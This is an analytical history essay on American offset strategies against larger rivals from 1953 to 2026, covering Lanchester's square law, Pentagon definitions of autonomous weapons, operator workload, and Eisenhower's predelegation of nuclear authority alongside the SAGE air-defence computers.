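# Offset strategies against larger rivals and the delegation of targeting to machines, 1953 to 2026

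## What an offset strategy is and what it means to delegate a targeting decision

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an enemy's greater numbers, or another enemy strength, with a different kind of advantage instead of matching the enemy unit for unit. The term comes from American defence planning and usually refers to three efforts: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines from 2014. A military that expects to fight with fewer soldiers, tanks or ships than its enemy has an obvious reason to let machines find, choose and attack targets. The historical question is whether seeking an offset reliably leads militaries to do this. Answering it requires defining what counts as an offset and exactly what a person gives up when a machine takes part in an attack.

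### Offsets, better weapons and more weapons

An offset strategy, as Ylli Bajraktari described it to Manea (2025) in *CSDS-SWJ Strategy Debriefs*, is a deliberate, long-term way to counter an adversary's advantages, often its numbers or geographic position, by drawing on strengths of a different kind. Bajraktari is a former aide to Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who led the Third Offset. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, gives a similar definition but adds that planners design against advantages they already know about.

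An example of Hasik's from before the First World War helps distinguish an offset from matching and modernization. Germany had fewer battleships than Britain, and building more of them would have been matching. Modernization meant building a better one, as Britain did in 1906 with HMS *Dreadnought*. That ship made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own large stock, which gave the German naval chief, Tirpitz, some hope of catching up. In Hasik's view, the offset was submarines, but Germany underinvested in them while it built a surface fleet that spent most of the war in port.

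The same distinction applies to American programmes. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief from 1977 to 1981, wrote that the 1970s effort was meant to give outnumbered American forces equipment that multiplied what each of them could do, not only to build better weapons than the Soviet ones. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the RAND Corporation, contrasts this with the 1990s, when the Pentagon kept modernizing its aircraft and networks but had no particular enemy advantage to offset. In practice, offsets and modernization overlap, since the build-up of the 1980s also included the M-1 Abrams, a better tank but hardly a different kind of advantage.

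Matching a rival's strength is easier to recognize than offsetting it. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *MCDP 1-1* uses President Kennedy's policy of flexible response as its example of a "symmetrical" strategy. The policy met Soviet military power "strength for strength", although it also used American economic and political advantages. The manual treats neither approach as better in itself, but matching is expensive, and an offset appeals mainly to a state that cannot or will not pay for it. An offset also has to be hard to copy. Hasik argues that a real offset would mean investing in fields where the United States excelled and China did not and could not, and he doubts that AI is such a field.

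| Name | Date | Rival | Rival's advantage | Chosen edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Offset | 1950s | Soviet Union and its allies | Larger ground forces in Europe | Nuclear weapons, both battlefield and long-range |
| Second Offset | Mid-1970s to late 1980s | Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact | Larger ground forces, now with nuclear parity behind them | Precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors |
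| Third Offset | 2014 to 2018 | China and Russia | Long-range missiles and air defences that keep American forces at a distance | AI and autonomy, with new ways of fighting |

The Third Offset fits the pattern least well. According to Gentile and colleagues, the aim had shifted from cancelling an enemy's greater numbers to meeting the particular difficulties of fighting China and Russia, and the strategy's leaders did not always agree on which technologies it involved.

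### Names given in hindsight

Nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a First Offset, and the idea that Eisenhower's nuclear policy was the first of a series came later. Gentile and colleagues call the numbered terms "ahistorical". They write that a few architects of the earlier efforts adopted the vocabulary afterwards, and that advocates of the Third Offset then used it more fully to make their case. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that some officials, including Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, did describe the 1970s effort as an offset, though without capital letters. Hasik goes further, saying that Brown himself named the 1977 plan the "Offset Strategy" and counting 15 uses of the word "offset" in Brown's annual report for the 1982 fiscal year.

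The list of three numbered offset strategies was drawn up in hindsight and leaves out related episodes. Kennedy's flexible response dealt with the same large Soviet army but has no number, and neither does the high-technology modernization of the 1990s. Episodes were listed because the United States turned to a new technology, so anyone who studies only those three will find that it always did. Learning what outnumbered militaries usually do requires studying the other episodes as well.

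Describing the offsets as a series also suggests that the first two worked. Gentile and colleagues point out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested them, so the Third Offset rested on an understanding of history "that cannot be proven". Europe would have stayed at peace whether the weapons deterred an attack or Moscow never meant to attack. The Second Offset came closest to a test in 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's large army within six weeks with few losses. Later researchers have attributed part of that result to the weakness of the Iraqi army and to the coalition's unity, leadership and supply system, and Iraq was a far weaker opponent than the one the Americans had designed the weapons for. The sequence was useful to Work as an argument inside the Pentagon, which does not make it false but is a good reason to examine each case separately.

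### What "numerically superior" can mean

A rival can be larger in some ways, such as soldiers, tanks, ships, missiles or factories, and smaller in others. In the early Cold War, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe, according to Gentile and colleagues. But the United States led the world in research and mass production in the same decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017).

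Which of these counted for more depended on how long a war would last, because an advantage in output is worth little to an army that loses in the first weeks. The United States had fought two world wars and the Korean War with an ocean to protect it and time to turn its resources into weapons. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 made American planners doubt that they would have such time again, because both sides mobilized fast and losses in armoured units reached 50 percent.

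The comparison of nuclear forces was also mixed. Brown reported to Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, but that the United States still had a shrinking lead in nuclear-capable aircraft. Gentile and colleagues add that nobody has rigorously checked Brown's claims, which is a reason for caution when a defence ministry counts its rival's weapons in a budget request.

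Relative strength also depends on location. In 2018, Hasik credited Russia with *local* advantages in armoured forces and air defences, which it could hold while being the smaller power overall. He wrote that China's lead was in guided missiles, which it had nearly a continent to hide in. In 2025, Bajraktari focused on ships, arguing that if the United States cannot match China "ship-for-ship", it has to make up the numbers with cheap autonomous systems.

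The choice of measure affects the remedy. A planner worried about tanks wants a weapon that destroys many of them, while one worried about incoming missiles wants interceptors. As Hasik describes, the defender carries a limited number of interceptors, and each often costs more than the missile it stops. Neither problem by itself leads to a machine that picks targets.

### The five steps of an attack

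In the late 1970s, the American programme Assault Breaker worked on using missiles to attack tank columns well behind the front. Such an attack has five steps: detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it for attack, authorizing the attack and carrying it out.

Detection means noticing that something is on the road. An observer can do it through binoculars, or software can flag moving dots in a radar picture. Identification means determining that the dots are enemy tanks and not lorries, tractors or friendly vehicles. An analyst may do this by studying a photograph. Automatic target recognition, which is software that classifies objects from sensor data, may do it by comparing the shapes with stored examples.

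Selection is the choice of one column over another ten kilometres north, or of the third vehicle in a column over the fourth. An officer can make that choice on a map before launch, or the missile can fly to the area, search the road with its own sensor and pick a vehicle.

Authorization is permission to attack a target that a person or machine has selected. It involves questions that cannot be answered directly from sensor data, such as whether the rules of engagement allow the strike and whether a village beside the road makes it unlawful. A machine can take over this step only in a limited sense. A person sets conditions in advance, such as a stretch of road and a two-hour period, and the software checks that they hold. The person still gives permission, but does so earlier and for targets they have not seen.

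In homing weapons, machines long ago took over the last step, launching the missile and steering it to impact, and few people object to that.

American policy classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous mainly by whether a person selects the targets. The current rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), whose definitions most American debate has borrowed. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days. It counts a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if an operator decides which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack, even if a machine acquires, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the targets already selected, times the shot and guides the weapon to its target.

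A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so an officer who sends a missile against a column on the road has selected the target, even if the missile determines which vehicle to hit. The officer could also send the same missile to destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley, but that would leave the selection to the missile, because a tank model is not a specific target group.

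When the enemy moves, it can be unclear whether a person or a machine chose the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the officer's original choice may no longer cover them. This situation is probably common, because tanks scatter when threatened.

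### Full autonomy, supervised autonomy and decision support

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "human out of the loop". The phrase can mislead because, as the agency's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, a person still judges the situation and decides to send the weapon before it may operate by itself.

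With supervised autonomy, or a "human on the loop", the machine also selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. The U.S. Department of Defense classifies this as a type of autonomous weapon. The supervisor has a real veto with a minute to consider each attack, but very little of one with two seconds while the machine engages a dozen incoming missiles. The department is nonetheless more lenient in the second case, waiving its special senior review for supervised weapons that protect bases, vehicles and ships against saturation attacks, which involve more weapons at once than a defence can handle, as long as the targets are objects and not people.

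In decision support, software proposes or ranks targets and a person gives final approval. A machine may then do most of the detecting and identifying, and much of the selecting. The directive doesn't cover this software because it is not itself a weapon. Just Security describes this as a growing gap and cites the 2026 war in Iran, where AI already automated or advised on parts of the targeting process before anyone aimed a weapon. A military could therefore delegate much of its targeting without fielding any autonomous weapons, and counting those weapons would not show how much it had delegated.

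A weapon may also be able to do more than its owner allows. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission on its own. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator has to approve each attack, which puts the person "in" the loop. A change of orders could remove that requirement overnight, and an outsider examining the drone would see no difference.

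American policy does not forbid such a change, though many people believe it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist.

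### Subordinates and machines

Commanders delegated decisions long before they had computers. A general who lets a lieutenant choose which tanks to fire on has delegated a targeting decision. To the general, this may look much like delegating it to a missile, because in both cases the general learns the result afterwards.

The lieutenant, however, can understand what the order was for, notice that the column is full of refugees, and radio back with a question or refuse. A court can also try the lieutenant. The U.S. Department of Defense accordingly places the duty to act with care and within the law of war on the persons who authorize, direct or operate a weapon, a group that includes a subordinate but not the weapon itself. The weapon's makers and testers have to foresee the refugees, or the commander has to choose a time and place in which there will be none. The department's directive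 requires a weapon that cannot keep within the commander's intended time and area to break off or get further input from an operator, but engineers must build in that behaviour beforehand. If the drones in the case of the scattered tanks go on to attack unlawfully, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how responsibility would fall on the commander who approved the first target.

Either kind of delegation can happen without the other. Eisenhower gave certain commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, an arrangement known as predelegation, but no machine selected targets. A general could also personally control every missile launch while letting the missile select which tanks to hit.

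## Why being outnumbered might lead to machine targeting

An army that expects to meet three enemy tanks for each of its own must destroy more targets per soldier than the enemy does. Each soldier has limited time and attention, and so can find, judge and fire at only so many targets. A machine that does part of this work faster, or for many weapons at once, raises that limit, which gives the army a reason to delegate the work. Every step of this argument can fail. The army may find a way to fight in which numbers matter less. Its supply of missiles may limit it more than its soldiers' attention does. The machine may mistake lorries for tanks, and a commander who knows this may refuse to use it.

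### What it costs to be outnumbered three to one

The usual estimate of how much being outnumbered matters comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked it out in a series of 1914 articles that became the book *Aircraft in Warfare*. Lanchester argued that in a sword fight, a man normally faces one opponent, however many others stand behind that opponent. With guns, all of a larger force can fire at once, so each man in the smaller force takes more fire than he can return.

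Call the number of units in the smaller force *A* and the number in the larger force *B*. Let *a* and *b* be the number of enemy units that one unit on each side knocks out per minute. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

*dA/dt* = −*bB*

*dB/dt* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product at the start wins. Under this rule, called the square law, a force's strength grows in proportion to the effectiveness of each unit, but with the square of the number of units. The sides are even when *aA*² = *bB*², so if *B* is three times *A*, *a* has to be nine times *b*.

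If 300 tanks fight 100 equally effective tanks, they destroy all 100 and lose about 17. If each of the 100 is three times as effective as an enemy tank, the smaller force still loses, but destroys about 55 enemy tanks. To fight on even terms, its tanks must be nine times as effective, because each has three opponents to destroy and, facing three times the fire, survives only a third as long. In Lanchester's own example, a machine-gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen, but replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 gunners rather than 63, because the enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen.

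The ninefold figure depends on assumptions that real battles often break. Every unit must be in range and fighting, each side must know where its surviving enemies are and shift its fire to them, and effectiveness must stay constant. Neither side can receive reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes. Lanchester knew the law fails when gunners fire at an area instead of at individual men. A larger force then also gives them more to hit, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons three times as good rather than nine times.

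Lanchester expected the square law to hold in the air, where a gunner aims at one aircraft at a time. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, checked this against data from several air campaigns and found that air combat did not follow the law but showed an asymmetry between attack and defence. On the ground, armies have long used the rule of thumb that an attacker needs to outnumber the defender three to one, which Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, traces to Lanchester's work. If three to one is the break-even point, the square law implies that defenders are about nine times as effective per unit as their attackers, even without machines choosing their targets.

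The square law also gives an outnumbered side a reason to seek more units rather than better ones. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) applied it to the air war of 1945 in a RAND study of AI and warfare. *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, ScienceBlog's account of the study, reports that Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, but that three times as many P-51s were enough to cancel that advantage. By the study's estimate, a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a cheap robotic fighter. Equal spending would therefore buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, which under the square law would outweigh a quality advantage of up to 22 to one.

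Scharre (2015), in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, had reached a similar conclusion about the Third Offset. With cheap uncrewed vehicles, "it may be the United States bringing numbers to the fight", and Scharre doubted that "offset" was still the right word. An outnumbered military could field many such vehicles without letting them choose targets. In one of Scharre's examples, small aircraft search roads for mobile missiles by themselves and send the coordinates back to people, who decide whether to attack.

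### How many operators an attack needs

Machine targeting helps only if human attention limits the number of kills. Suppose 300 enemy vehicles are exposed on a road for 20 minutes, and a person needs two minutes to guide each missile to its target. One operator can guide ten missiles in that time, so destroying the column would take 30 operators even if every missile hit.

If a missile guides itself after launch, its operator might need only 15 seconds to pick a vehicle on a screen and fire. An officer could instead choose the whole column and leave the missiles to select which vehicle each will hit.

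| What the person does | Time needed | Operators if every shot hits | Operators if one shot in ten hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each vehicle and guides the missile to it | 2 minutes per shot | 30 | 300 |
| Picks each vehicle; the missile guides itself | 15 seconds per shot | 4 | 38 |
| Picks the column; the missiles choose the vehicles | One decision | 1 | 1 |

Most of the saving in people comes from self-guidance, which leaves only the last step of the attack to the missile. Letting the missiles also choose which vehicles to hit saves three more people if every shot hits, and 37 more if nine in ten miss. The case for machine selection is therefore much stronger for cheap, inaccurate weapons than for accurate ones. Even a missile that chooses its own target may count as only semi-autonomous under American policy.

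The number of operators needed depends on how many targets there are and how long they stay exposed, not on the size of the defending army. A larger army would need the same 30 people to stop this column, but would find them more easily. Thirty people is not many even for a small army, so it might instead be short of launchers or radio links close enough to the road.

With hundreds of weapons in the air at once, though, nobody can direct each one. The think tank CNAS (2015) argued that as a swarm (a group of robots that coordinate with one another) grows, people have to control it as a whole instead of managing its members. This leaves open which decisions the members make. A person could, for example, give the whole swarm a search area and still approve every attack.

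Attention may also matter less than information. Heitzenrater and colleagues concluded that local units would still need to make their own decisions with AI, because they know things that headquarters does not. The researchers also expect AI to help with hiding, for instance by directing decoys and fake radio traffic. If half the vehicles on the road are decoys, picking targets faster with a machine may only waste missiles more quickly.

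### Why a commander might refuse

An army may have a machine that can choose targets and still not let it do so. Massie (2016), in *Autonomy and the Future Force*, quotes the historian Lynn White's remark that "a new device merely opens a door". Massie, a Royal Air Force officer, treats autonomy as delegation, which depends on trust. People trust a machine when its surroundings are predictable and they can be fairly sure of the outcome, as with an airliner's autopilot. They trust it less as it gets closer to an enemy who reacts to it. This is a problem for an outnumbered army, which most needs help near the enemy, where its commanders have least reason to trust the machine.

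Massie also doubts the expected saving in personnel. Someone who has to step in when the machine fails needs the same skill and grasp of the situation as someone doing the job without it. An army that keeps such a person for every few weapons may save very little.

Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries are often slow to adopt new capabilities. Horowitz expects trust in a technology to be badly matched to its performance for much of its life. People tend to overestimate the technology early on, and later they may still distrust it after it has improved. A military could therefore delegate targeting to machines too soon or too late, whatever the size of its enemy.

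### Jamming, speed, cost and shortage of people

Four other pressures can push a military towards machine targeting. Outnumbered forces often face them, but a larger force can face any of them too.

A remotely controlled weapon depends on a radio link, and when the enemy jams it, as both sides have done in Ukraine, the weapon must abort or continue without its operator. Long-range military networks have a poor record even without much interference. Hasik recalls the U.S. Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme to link 14 kinds of crewed and uncrewed systems. In 2008 independent reviewers called its network "an unresolved technical challenge", and the defense secretary cancelled the programme the next year. Jamming does not by itself require a machine to select targets, because an operator can pick a tank while the link still works and leave the drone to follow it for the last few hundred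 metres. Davis mentions another remedy, connecting the drone to its operator by fibre-optic cable.

Short warning times leave fewer alternatives to machine targeting. Warships have automatic guns because an incoming missile may allow only seconds to respond. In Massie's land example, a commander can clear an area of friendly aircraft and let a Patriot air-defence battery detect, assess and engage whatever enters it. An attack on a computer network may also move too fast for a person to respond. This pressure comes from the speed of the attack, so a single fast missile is enough to create it, though a saturation attack makes it worse.

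NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at machine speed may win or lose sooner, and that fear of a quick defeat could lead nuclear states' leaders to automate a first strike. Horowitz's later work comes closest to the claim that weakness drives delegation. Horowitz argues that the less confident a nuclear state is that it could strike back after an attack, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. But this kind of weakness depends on how vulnerable a state's weapons are, rather than just how many it has. A state with a thousand missiles in known locations may worry more about its ability to strike back than one with a few well-hidden submarines.

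There is still little evidence on speed. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, wrote that the effect of autonomous weapons on stability had received little systematic attention. Nearly a decade later, Horowitz found that militaries had only begun to put AI into nuclear systems, so no one could yet measure the effect.

Cheap weapons give a more direct reason to economize on attention, because a force that uses them to make up for a shortage of missiles can run short of operators instead. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. If one drone in ten succeeds, 130 drones destroy 13 targets, against one for the Javelin. But each drone needs a pilot while it flies, and at ten minutes a flight, 130 drones would take up nearly 22 hours of pilots' time.

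Doing the operator's work on board also takes power. According to Davis, a small drone could carry one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors and a spare battery, but could run the processor for only about ten seconds. Simpler recognition software can run on smaller chips. Davis writes that for most drones, a computer on the ground does this analysis.

A country can also be short of people rather than equipment, with plenty of aircraft but too few pilots. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* examined army sizes in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, and weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth. This evidence supports the idea that machines replace soldiers, but the technology changed first and armies shrank as a result, whereas the causal argument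 has the shortage of soldiers coming first. A historian who saw only a small army with advanced weapons could easily conclude that it had bought them because it was small. Scharre points out that robots also create work because they need maintenance, though an army could keep many of them in boxes during peacetime.

### Other explanations for the same weapons

If new technology can shrink armies, it may also lead them to delegate targeting to machines, whatever the enemy's numbers. Davis reports that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, and that cameras and computers have also become much cheaper. Hasik adds that commercial companies do much of the best work on AI and autonomy, so rival states can obtain the same technology. If availability is the main cause, we should expect militaries to delegate targeting soon after the parts become good and cheap,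 with little regard to changes in the balance of forces.

Competition could produce the same result. Davis describes military innovation as a "Red Queen" race, in which each side must keep advancing just to hold its position. Each side adopts what works because its enemy will too. The larger force then has as much reason to automate as the smaller one, and perhaps more money. If an outnumbered state automated first, that would be some evidence that being outnumbered was a cause, but only if its rival did not automate at about the same time for its own reasons.

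If militaries delegated targeting because attacks were fast, rather than because they were outnumbered, machines should take over first in air and missile defence, even in navies that outnumber their enemies. Weapons that search for tanks should come later or not at all. Widespread automatic ship defences would therefore suggest that missile speed led to autonomy, and would be only weak evidence that offset strategies did.

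These explanations can all be partly true of the same weapon. A small army might buy a drone that picks its own targets because it is outnumbered, because the enemy jams its radios and because the chips have become cheap. Comparing it with a larger army that faces the same jamming and can buy the same chips would separate the effect of being outnumbered from the other two causes.

### Offsets that leave the choice of target to people

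A weaker force can also make numbers count for less by preventing the enemy from shooting back. In Lanchester's equations this means making *b*, the effectiveness of each enemy unit, very small. Stealth aircraft do this, and their pilots can still choose what to bomb. Even a very large stock of anti-aircraft missiles is nearly useless against these aircraft if the enemy cannot track them.

Greater range has a similar effect. Davis estimates that a drone operator can attack a tank six times before the tank is close enough to fire back. In a simulated battle between two drone swarms, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that when the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The exact figure applies only to that scenario, but an advantage of this size could matter more than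 who selects the targets.

Long-range combat also needs a different mathematical model, because Lanchester's equations describe continuous fire, while missiles arrive in salvos that a defender may partly intercept. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a model for salvos and found, as Davis recounts, that a weaker but dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one by landing the first effective salvo. Under those conditions the weaker side gains most from finding the enemy first, and people can select the targets before launch.

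Larger warheads also save attention, because one decision can destroy many vehicles. Someone aiming a nuclear weapon at a crossroads does not need to distinguish tanks from lorries.

Several of Hasik's alternatives to the Third Offset's focus on AI would leave targeting much as it was. The U.S. Navy could put more missiles on more ships, or use existing anti-aircraft missiles against ships, as the Pentagon had already arranged with the SM-6. A distant blockade could exploit China's dependence on sea trade while keeping American forces away from most Chinese missiles. Lasers and rail-guns, which fire projectiles with electricity, could provide almost unlimited ammunition against missile attacks. It is less clear that they would leave targeting much as it was, since a crew facing a large barrage might still need a computer to choose what to shoot at first.

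Hasik also doubts that AI and autonomy necessarily make up for an enemy's advantages in numbers and distance. Drones released from long-range aircraft might offset those advantages in a particular battle. But defending Eastern Europe or the western Pacific with them would require keeping robots on watch there continuously, unless the aircraft could arrive in time.

### Questions to put to each case

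1. Was the state outnumbered, and in what? What counts is the balance that planners believed they faced when they chose the weapon, even if they had it wrong.

2. Which targeting step passed to a machine? Selection matters more here than guidance, and delegation to a subordinate belongs in the record separately.

3. Did the military field the weapon? Research programmes and demonstrations show what planners wanted to try. A weapon in service, with orders that allow it to select targets, shows that they were willing to rely on it.

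4. Did larger or stronger states do the same? If they did so at about the same time, availability, competition or the need for speed may explain the weapon just as well. The causal argument gains most from cases in which the outnumbered side handed over selection while a stronger rival with access to similar technology kept it in human hands.

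## Nuclear weapons as the first offset, 1953 to 1968

Reliance on nuclear weapons led Eisenhower to delegate the decision to use them to a few senior commanders. He did not delegate it to machines, but computers took over much of the work of tracking Soviet bombers in the same years. This was mainly because the bombers were fast and even a few could do great damage, not because the Soviet army was large.

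### The army Eisenhower decided not to build

Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, chose not to match the Soviet army. As Gentile and colleagues recount, he believed that matching it would mean tripling American forces in Europe, which would cripple the economy, and the allies could not or would not pay much more. He knew the problem from his time as NATO's first supreme commander. A planner from those years told the broadcaster WGBH that a respectable defence needed about 30 divisions on active duty and as many as 90 with reserves. NATO's members did not plan to provide that many, so the planners meant to fill the gap with nuclear weapons.

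Eisenhower's New Look policy did the same on a larger scale. In the policy paper NSC 162/2, the National Security Council (1953) set out to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. The government had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion. The council concluded that the main deterrent to an attack on Western Europe was American determination to retaliate with atomic weapons. In a war, the United States would treat these weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what that meant, according to Smith's *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*.

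The council was limited by money rather than manpower. It judged that enough qualified men came of military age each year for existing programmes, though it expected more complicated weapons to require more skill. Nuclear weapons also required little attention from soldiers in battle, because planners could choose most targets beforehand. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a speech in which Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command and its long-range bombers, listed 954 targets for immediate attack, including air bases, command centres and weapons stores. Because air bases do not move, LeMay did not need weapons that could search for them.

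### Permission in advance

President Truman had reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president and left the bombs with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. This arrangement was too slow for a strategy that relied on using them early. The Department of Defense (1956) warned Eisenhower that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown how long it might take to transfer the weapons to the military, even without an enemy attack. Storing them at bases abroad would save time but weaken control. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower felt control was already slipping when he met with advisers at the White House in December 1958. General Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that weapons kept elsewhere might not reach commanders in time.

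Eisenhower first gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons for air defence. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) traces the idea to a panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 1955 the panel recommended making nuclear warheads the main weapon against bombers, since a large blast would make up for poor aim. It also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", because there might be no time to reach the president once radar had detected a raid.

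Eisenhower granted this authority in April 1956 for air attacks on the United States, its territories and the air zones along its coasts. The Genie, a nuclear rocket for fighters to fire at bombers, entered service in January 1957. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told a magazine that year that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft without asking Washington, though he expected to be on the phone "when the thing went off". By 1961, air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

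On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, summarized it the next year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The new authorization added responses to attacks on the United States from the sea and to attacks on American forces abroad or in international waters, as well as retaliation for a nuclear attack on the American mainland. It would take effect only after the Pentagon wrote detailed instructions and the State Department and Eisenhower approved them, which took more than two years.

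### Who could fire, and at what

The instructions gave authority to a small group that included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. The 1957 authorization had allowed for delegation further down, to the commanders of individual field armies, fleets and air forces. In June 1958 Eisenhower said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", as Burr (2001) reports in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and wanted each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. According to the National Security Archive, he also did not want them to pass their authority down, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

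The instructions allowed commanders to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. At the December 1958 meeting Eisenhower asked whether they applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His aide Gordon Gray answered that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, "nuclear or non-nuclear". The European commander could therefore respond with nuclear weapons if Warsaw Pact armies overran the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery. This provision is the clearest link between the larger Soviet army and delegation, because it covered the kind of defeat that an outnumbered force had to fear.

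Eisenhower doubted that the wording would keep smaller clashes from escalating. He asked whether a commander would decide, after a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect his other ships. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. He had reason to worry, because Lay noticed that the drafts counted one submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an "attack" and let a commander assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether the attacker might instead come from a Middle Eastern country.

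An earlier draft had allowed strikes on any part of the Soviet and Chinese forces, but by December the officials had ruled out pursuit into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself had come under attack. Eisenhower kept revising the instructions through 1959. That November he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that he wanted to avoid "giving license" to the commanders, and he asked Gates to meet them to make sure they understood the limits.

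The resulting orders, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor. Under the Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander had to try all available means of communication and could assume an attack on the United States only after finding communication impossible. A loss of communication thus counted as evidence of an attack, although communications can fail for other reasons.

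The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) is the clearest outline of the rules. In it, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described four emergencies. By then, President Johnson had approved instructions basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | Contact with the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not required if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
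| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not required if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Every effort required | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort required that would not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

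Commanders had the most freedom to use nuclear weapons where time was short and few civilians were near the target. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using the weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces. The rules were stricter for the outnumbered troops in Europe, even though nuclear weapons were meant to make up for their smaller numbers.

### What the SAGE computers decided

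SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the machine that came closest to targeting in these years. It was a network of computer centres for defending North America against bombers. An Air Force film in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) shows how the work was divided between people and computers. Radars detected aircraft and sent the data to a centre, where the computer calculated their courses and displayed them as tracks. Operators passed unknown tracks to an identification section, whose staff decided which were hostile. A weapons director then chose to send fighters, and an intercept director supervised the chase while the computer guided the fighters.

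The guidance could go directly into an aircraft's controls. According to *SAGE and the F-106*, a technical description on an enthusiasts' forum, the F-106 fighter received messages from SAGE by data link. The fighter's computer turned them into speed, altitude and heading commands for the automatic flight controls.

Of the five targeting steps, machines did most of the detecting and much of the steering, while people identified the target, selected it and, within the president's advance permission, authorized the attack. The line between human and machine selection may have been less clear in practice. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) writes that SAGE also replaced manual methods of assigning targets to weapons. Both accounts could be right if the computer proposed matches and the director approved them, which would make SAGE an early decision-support system. In a mass raid, the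 director might have had time for little more than approval. The Air Force made the film to reassure the public, so it is weak evidence of how much thought each decision would have received.

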